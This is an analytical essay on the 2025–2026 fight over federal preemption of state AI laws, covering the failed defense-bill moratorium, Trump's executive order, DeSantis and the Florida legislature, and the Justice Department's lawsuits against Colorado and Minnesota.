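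DeSantis's position was close to both of theirs. In June 2026, when the White House was again looking for a way to preempt state laws, he wrote that doing so without "a sensible federal framework" would be "just an amnesty for Big Tech", according to the Washington Examiner's *DeSantis lambastes White House over possibility of blocking state-level AI laws* (2026). This suggests that he could accept preemption if it came with the right federal law, though "sensible" is vague enough that he could reject whatever Congress proposes. Bonta would have been harder to satisfy, because he wanted any federal law to be "a floor, not a ceiling", so that states could always add stricter rules. That would have preserved the patchwork of state laws that supporters of a single national rule wanted to end.

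Supporters could reply that Congress might take years to agree, while states kept passing laws and companies kept paying to follow them. That is a reasonable worry, but a moratorium would also have reduced the industry's incentive to bargain. A company facing fifty sets of rules has a strong reason to accept a federal law that imposes real duties on it, and less reason once Congress has suspended the state rules.

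A Bloomberg report carried by Insurance Journal mentioned compromise proposals circulating in Congress that would have replaced the state efforts with a narrow set of federal standards. But House leaders never published a text for doubtful members to read.

### How the measure failed

Sacks and Scalise led the push to add the measure to the defense bill, but it faced resistance within days. Mike Rogers of Alabama, the Republican chair of the House Armed Services Committee, said he would oppose it. He said that negotiators customarily add unrelated measures to the bill only when the "four corners" of the relevant committees agree, meaning the senior Republican and the senior Democrat in each chamber. The Washington Examiner's *AI regulation ban eludes White House despite defense bill push* reported that he understood they did not. Jack Reed of Rhode Island, the top Democrat on the Senate Armed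 Services Committee, called the measure a giveaway to Big Tech. On 20 November, two days after Trump endorsed the plan, Wittman predicted that it would be "out".

Rogers's custom gave senior Democrats something close to a veto, and Democrats also had leverage on the Senate floor. Republicans held 53 seats, so they needed at least seven more votes to reach 60. Ed Markey and Elizabeth Warren, both of Massachusetts, urged their Democratic colleagues to oppose any version of the defense bill that contained the moratorium, writing that "Democrats have direct control over whether the AI moratorium is enacted into law" (Markey and Warren, 2025). In the House, the Congressional Progressive Caucus voted by a supermajority to oppose adding any such language. Republican leaders had to allow for the possibility that enough Democrats would vote down a defense bill over AI, though this was never tested.

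Republicans were divided as well. Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, who had led the governors against the summer moratorium, opposed this one too. So did Spencer Cox of Utah, who wrote that the country had already let social media companies damage children's mental health: "Let's not do it again." Hawley warned that the measure would stop states from dealing with deepfake pornography and protecting children online, and pointed out that many of the laws at risk came from Republican states. But he told Fox News that he wanted a national standard, and suggested that Congress begin by banning chatbots for minors. Ron Johnson of Wisconsin, who had helped to block the summer moratorium, doubted that Congress could write a good framework.

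Outside Congress, more than 200 state legislators signed a letter against the measure. Bonta sent his own letter on 21 November, and Pluribus News' *Trump’s AI preemption push sparks GOP outcry in states* reported opposition to preemption from Republican attorneys general. Demand Progress' *AI Executive Order a Giveaway to David Sacks & Big Tech* (2025) describes a coalition of more than 250 organizations that the group led against the addition.

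On Tuesday 2 December, John Thune, the Senate majority leader, called the moratorium "controversial" and said, "Both sides are kind of dug in." He told the Washington Examiner (*Thune casts doubt on AI moratorium pushed by White House*) that the White House was still working with members of both chambers to find "something that works but preserves states' rights". Scalise gave up on adding preemption to the defense bill the same day. He said the bill "wasn't the best place for this to fit", though he and his allies were "still looking at other places". He also said preemption was the kind of bill "you have to build a separate coalition on", which came close to admitting that the defense bill's supporters would not pass it.

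The negotiators released their final text on Sunday 7 December without the measure, according to an article from The Hill that the blog Spiegelstuff (2025) reposted. Neither chamber had included preemption in the version it passed earlier, and the negotiators did not add it. Some reports nevertheless described this as Congress removing the provision, and The Washington Stand wrote that the Senate had already passed the bill on 2 December.

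Lawmakers were willing to legislate on AI where they could agree. The law barred the Defense Department from using DeepSeek's models and set up a committee of senior officials to plan for far more capable AI (Kraus, 2026, *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling*). DeSantis had proposed a similar restriction on DeepSeek for Florida's agencies three days before the bill's text came out.

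### How much DeSantis mattered

DeSantis was one of the best-known Republicans to oppose the measure. The Washington Post named him first among the governors in its article on the Republican split. It reported that in Crystal River on 21 November he had compared the attempt to block state AI laws to pandemic mask mandates. StateScoop's *State AI law moratorium omitted from 2026 defense bill* quoted his "subsidy" post as an example of Republican resistance.

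There is no public evidence that DeSantis changed a vote in Congress. The measure never came to a vote, so he could only have influenced the private negotiations. The members who explained their positions gave other reasons. Rogers cited committee custom, and Wittman cited the lack of a federal framework. Reed was very unlikely to have followed a Republican governor. Hawley, Blackburn and Johnson had fought the summer moratorium months before DeSantis's November posts. Transformer's *Another preemption defeat shows the AI industry is fighting a losing battle*, written just after Scalise conceded, credits a broad coalition that included child-safety groups, Steve Bannon and Bernie Sanders, and does not mention DeSantis.

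A better case for DeSantis's influence is that he made it easier for other Republicans to resist Trump. Sacks had said that the summer moratorium failed because Republicans did not want to look like supporters of Big Tech. In November, DeSantis was making that accusation from the right, as governor of a large Republican state. A hesitant member of Congress could cite him, Sanders or Cox to show that opposing preemption was a conservative position. This is plausible, but no member is known to have confirmed it.

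Sacks's post of 8 December also suggests that the White House thought critics like DeSantis were worth answering, though the defense bill was settled by then. In it, Sacks denied that he was proposing an "AI amnesty", the phrase DeSantis used that same day. MRC Free Speech America presented the post as an attempt to reassure state politicians like DeSantis.

DeSantis did not claim credit for the omission. Raw Story's *National GOP reamed by Ron DeSantis over AI oversight* reported that he wrote on 8 December that he doubted Congress had the votes because the idea was "so unpopular with the public". A June survey by the Pew Research Center loosely fits that explanation. Half of American adults were more concerned than excited about AI's growing presence in daily life, up from 37% in 2021, though the question was not about preemption. The measure would probably have failed even if DeSantis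 had stayed silent, because it would still have faced Rogers's objection, the Democrats' votes in the Senate and the Republicans who had already beaten it once.

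## The signed executive order, and what Florida did next

President Trump signed the executive order on 11 December 2025, four days after negotiators released the defense bill without preemption. He kept most of the leaked draft, including the task force to sue states and the threat to their broadband funding. But he dropped its attack on California's SB 53 and singled out only Colorado's AI law, as Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026) noted.

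The biggest change concerned the federal law that White House advisers were to draft for Congress. Trump still wanted it to override state AI laws that conflicted with his policy, but he now told the advisers to leave some subjects to the states:

- child safety
- data centers and other AI computing infrastructure, apart from general permitting reforms
- state governments' own purchase and use of AI
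- "other topics", which the administration would settle later

None of these exemptions was in the leaked draft. The law firm Gibson Dunn, in *President Trump's Latest Executive Order on AI Seeks to Preempt State Laws* (2025), attributed them to "intense pressure from Republican-controlled states such as Florida", but it was an outside observer and did not say who had asked for what. Its explanation does fit the three named subjects, which match parts of DeSantis's proposal: parental controls on chatbots, limits on data centers, and the ban on Chinese AI tools in state agencies. But other Republicans, including Sanders, Cox and Hawley, had also pressed the White House about children, and Sacks had promised three days before the signing to leave child safety and local infrastructure alone. Florida probably helped to win the exemptions, but how much DeSantis himself contributed is unknown.

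The exemptions applied only to the bill that the advisers would write, so the task force could still sue over a child safety law. They also covered only three subjects, which left out some of DeSantis's proposals, such as his rules on insurance claims and on the use of a person's likeness.

### Whether an executive order can override a state law

At his roundtable in Jupiter on 15 December, DeSantis said an executive order "can't block states". He said preemption has to come from Congress, using its powers under Article I of the Constitution. According to Fox Business' *DeSantis says Florida can regulate AI despite Trump’s executive order*, he added that Florida's plans were "very consistent" with the order anyway, and that the state would be "well positioned to prevail" if the Justice Department sued.

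He was right about the Constitution. Bullock, who analyzed the leaked draft for the Institute for Law and AI, a legal research group, wrote that a president generally cannot override state laws on his own, and that the draft did not claim he could. The Tenth Amendment leaves to the states whatever powers the Constitution does not give the federal government, but Congress has the power to regulate interstate commerce, so the amendment would be little help to Florida against a well-drafted federal AI statute.

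But DeSantis's point about Article I does not dispose of the order's lawsuits, grant conditions or agency actions.

A lawsuit can succeed only if a judge finds the state law unlawful. The theory supporters of preemption had promoted most was the dormant Commerce Clause, which Bullock considered "legally meritless" against the laws the draft targeted. The leading case is *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), in which the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to California's ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs. Producers in other states had objected that the ban would force them to change how they raised pigs, which is similar to Sacks's complaint about California and AI models. Bullock reads the decision to mean that a state law generally survives unless its purpose is to favor local businesses over out-of-state ones.

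Supporters of the theory prefer an older case, *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970). Under *Pike*, a court can strike down even a neutral law if its burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefits. In that case, Arizona wanted cantaloupes grown in the state to be packed there too, purely to help its own growers, and the Court distinguished this from safety laws. To win under *Pike* against a law like SB 53, the government would have to persuade a judge that the law does almost nothing for safety, and judges usually leave that sort of question to legislatures. Bullock thought a state would probably lose if it put heavy duties on outside developers and exempted its own. DeSantis had proposed nothing of the kind, so his confidence about the Commerce Clause seems justified. Florida's chances are less clear in a First Amendment case over, say, a rule requiring companies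 to disclose information.

Bullock took the threat to grants more seriously than the threat of lawsuits. A state might drop an AI bill to avoid waiting years for its broadband money, even if it would have won in court. The administration's legal authority to withhold the money was uncertain. In November 2025, a federal court in Rhode Island struck down Transportation Department grant conditions that required recipients to help with immigration enforcement. The court found that the department had exceeded its authority under the grant laws, acted arbitrarily and violated the Constitution's Spending Clause. Bullock thought states could plausibly make all three arguments about broadband money, but he declined to predict the result.

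Gibson Dunn's lawyers were more dismissive, doubting that about $20 billion, spread across all the states, would change many decisions, least of all California's. They may be right about California but wrong about poorer states. Bullock quotes Daniel Cochrane and Jack Fitzhenry, who argued during the summer fight that small conservative states with large rural populations need this money, while California and New York can afford to do without it. If they are right, the threat would work best on Republican states.

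The agencies were in the weakest legal position. The FCC had never claimed the power to regulate AI companies. Even Lawrence Spiwak, a supporter of preemption whom Bullock quotes, called an attempt to use the Communications Act for this purpose "a Quixotic exercise in futility". Trump had asked the FTC only for a policy statement, which lacks the force of law.

### The Justice Department in court

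The Attorney General set up the task force in a memo dated 9 January 2026, titled *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force*. Its first known challenge to a state law came in April, when the Department of Justice joined a lawsuit that Elon Musk's company xAI had filed against Colorado. Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law* describes this as apparently the federal government's first attempt to invalidate a state AI law since the order.

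The Justice Department argued that Colorado's law violated the Equal Protection Clause because developers would have to discriminate by race, sex or religion to prevent discrimination, according to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Joins Musk’s xAI Suit Against Colorado AI Discrimination Law* (2026). Colorado's attorney general then agreed not to enforce the law against xAI until the court ruled on the company's request for an injunction, as Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* explains.

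By mid-July Colorado had repealed the law. Sequeira (2026), in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*, reported that a new federal proposal still singled out the law. The lawsuit may have hastened the repeal, but the law already faced opposition within the state. Governor Jared Polis had signed it with reservations and supported federal preemption as a way to get rid of it.

Minnesota resisted more strongly. Its legislature had banned AI "nudification" tools, which turn a picture of a real person into a realistic nude, with penalties of $500,000 per violation. xAI sued on 27 July, arguing that the ban violated the First Amendment, and the Justice Department filed in support of the company (Constantin, 2026, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*). On 4 September a federal judge refused to block the law, finding "without hesitation" that the balance of interests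 favored the state (Law360, *Musk's XAI Can't Block Minn. Ban On Image 'Nudification'*).

The ruling did not settle whether the ban is constitutional. AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* explains that the judge relied mainly on xAI's delay in suing and its failure to show irreparable harm, and that xAI has appealed. The case still matters for Florida, which has its own law against using AI to "nudify" people. It also shows that the administration was willing to side with an AI company against a state trying to stop sexual deepfakes.

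Many legislatures ignored the order. By June, Republican and Democratic states including Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, Connecticut and Oregon had passed AI laws, according to an Associated Press report in Fortune, *Just months after Trump warned states not to regulate AI* (2026).

### The Florida House and the AI Bill of Rights

DeSantis spent the winter campaigning for his proposals. In January he promised that Floridians would not be "roadkills of AI", according to Insurance Journal's *DeSantis Amplifies Warning on 'Real Perils' of AI, Data Centers* (2026). At a roundtable in Sarasota in February, he said that some AI advocates almost relished the idea of the technology displacing human beings and running society, and added, "Count me out on that."

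Tom Leek, the Republican state senator who sponsored the AI Bill of Rights, said its protections were "in line with what Trump wants", CBS News reported. The Florida Senate passed the bill by 35 votes to 2 on 4 March. It was then supposed to go through four House committees, but none took it up. Central Florida Public Media's *Senate approves House-obstructed ‘AI Bill of Rights’* (2026) quotes the Republican House speaker, Daniel Perez, as saying that "the federal government should take care of AI".

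DeSantis tried again by adding the bill to a special session on redistricting. On 28 April, the day the session opened, Perez said the House would not consider it. The Senate passed it anyway, 37 to 1. Perez told reporters that DeSantis was "not wrong" to want to protect children, but that Trump's order treated AI as a national security matter for the federal government. He said he expected Congress to act "soon". Sam Garrison, due to succeed Perez as speaker after the November elections, agreed. According to WGCU's *House again rejects DeSantis’ artificial intelligence, vaccine measures* (2026), DeSantis replied that it would be interesting to watch House Republicans "campaign as Big Tech enthusiasts".

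The White House seems to have encouraged Perez. In February The Daily Signal, a conservative news site, cited unnamed sources who said the White House had contacted him and his staff about opposing the bill. A White House official said that the administration supported AI rules that protect minors, and that any contrary reporting was "fatally flawed". That is hard to reconcile with a letter the White House had just sent to Utah, in which it said it was "categorically opposed" to a Republican bill that would have made AI companies publish safety and child-protection plans.

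But Perez may not have needed persuading. A source close to the House leadership told The Daily Signal that he opposed the bill before the White House contacted him, and his spokeswoman had taken a similar position on 8 December, before Trump signed the order. He also had other reasons to turn DeSantis down. WLRN (2026) reported that the two had feuded since Perez became speaker, and Perez rejected the governor's bill on vaccine exemptions the same day. *Florida Speaker Kills DeSantis AI Safeguards Bill* (Mitchell, 2026) noted that a super PAC tied to the investor Andreessen Horowitz had endorsed Perez a week earlier. He had already held his position for months, so the endorsement looks more like a reward for it than a cause of it.

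This weakens DeSantis's case against preemption. He had warned that Congress would stop Florida from protecting children. Congress did not act, but Florida still did not pass the protections, because Republicans in the state House would not vote on them. In Florida, the legislature proved a greater obstacle than Congress. His argument still holds in part, because a moratorium would have ruled out state protections for years, whereas a future legislature can still pass the bill. Several other states did use their freedom to legislate.

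DeSantis was right that the order could not bind Florida, but his legal argument did not account for its influence on Perez, who cited it as a reason not to legislate. Trump did not need to preempt a state AI law if Perez, a speaker friendly to him, would keep it from coming to a vote.

Erin Grall, a Republican and the only senator to vote against the bill in April, objected that it "weakens protections for parents", not that it regulated too much. In March she had tried to amend it to require schools to get a parent's permission before giving a child an AI teaching tool.

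### What Florida did pass

The legislature did approve rules for data centers, and DeSantis signed them on 7 May. The law, SB 484, requires the state's utility regulator to make large data centers pay the full cost of their electricity service, and it confirms that local governments can refuse to host them. Turner (2026), in *DeSantis signs bill adding regulations for 'hyper-scale' AI data centers*, quotes the governor as saying it was wrong for the world's richest companies to have individual Floridians "subsidize" their data centers.

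DeSantis had called the bill both "watered down" and "a pretty strong first step". He had wanted to stop local governments from keeping proposed data centers secret, but they can do so for up to a year under nondisclosure agreements. According to Route Fifty's *Florida has a new law regulating AI data centers* (2026), the House rewrote the bill after talks with the White House. In Putterman's *Donalds says FL law will prevent electric bill hikes from data centers* (2026), energy experts said the law does not guarantee that data centers won't push up electric bills, because much depends on how the regulator applies it.

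Florida enacted the part of DeSantis's package that a federal ban on state AI laws would probably not have affected, but not the chatbot rules that such a ban would have blocked.

On 1 June, Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. Latin Times' *Trump's Pick for Florida Governor Byron Donalds Breaks With Him on AI* (2026) reported that on the same day Donalds, the Republican congressman whom Trump had endorsed to succeed DeSantis, disagreed with the president over who should regulate AI.

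### Preemption in Congress in 2026

In March the White House published its own framework for a single federal standard. The most detailed proposal came on 4 June, when Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft. For three years it would preempt state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, but not laws about how people use or deploy them. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to publish how they deal with catastrophic risks, such as a foreseeable danger of killing or injuring more than 50 people. The government could fine them up to $1 million a day for breaking the safety rules.

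Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) cites a document from Trahan's office that lists frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois among those the bill would "federalize". State attorneys general could enforce the federal rules that replaced these laws. Brad Carson, who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, called preemption a "generational mistake" because it would stop states from going further than Congress as the technology changed.

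Florida would lose little under this draft, because DeSantis's chatbot rules were mostly about how companies offer a product to the public and would probably count as rules on deployment. The draft is also hard to call an amnesty, since it puts new duties on the largest developers, though it does much less about children.

Meanwhile, the White House offered to support federal online safety laws if Congress would block state AI laws, according to *White House offers to trade state AI preemption for federal online safety* (Stan, 2026). The package included the Kids Online Safety Act, age verification, and the NO FAKES Act, which deals with AI copies of a person's voice or likeness.

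On 11 June, after reports that the White House and its allies in Congress had met to revive preemption, DeSantis posted his warning about an "amnesty for Big Tech", the Washington Examiner reported. The White House's offer is a good test of what he meant by a "sensible" federal framework, because it would have put federal rules on two of the harms he had named, danger to children and misuse of people's likenesses. He might accept it if he only wanted those harms dealt with, but not if he wanted Florida to decide for itself.

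In September, Trump posted that he was the only "guardrail" needed, but DeSantis still wanted controls on AI, according to Turner (2026) in *Trump says he's the only 'guardrail' needed for AI data centers*. DeSantis also criticized Democrats' plans for AI oversight that month, Jacob B. (2026) wrote in *DeSantis Comments on Suggestion of Democrat AI Oversight* on the conservative site Twitchy.

In November the National Governors Association, which represents governors of both parties, proposed a federal framework for national risks that would leave states free to protect consumers, workers and children, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *‘Humans must stay in control’*. This would allow most of what DeSantis had proposed, but California might lose its law on frontier models if Congress decided that catastrophic risk was a national matter.

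The next defense bill, for fiscal year 2027, could give supporters of preemption another chance. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) reports that the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version by mid-October. In November the former Republican congressman Todd Tiahrt (2026), in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*, urged Congress to keep unrelated measures out of the bill, but his concern was export controls on AI chips. The bill was still pending on 17 November, about the same time of year that House leaders made their attempt in 2025.
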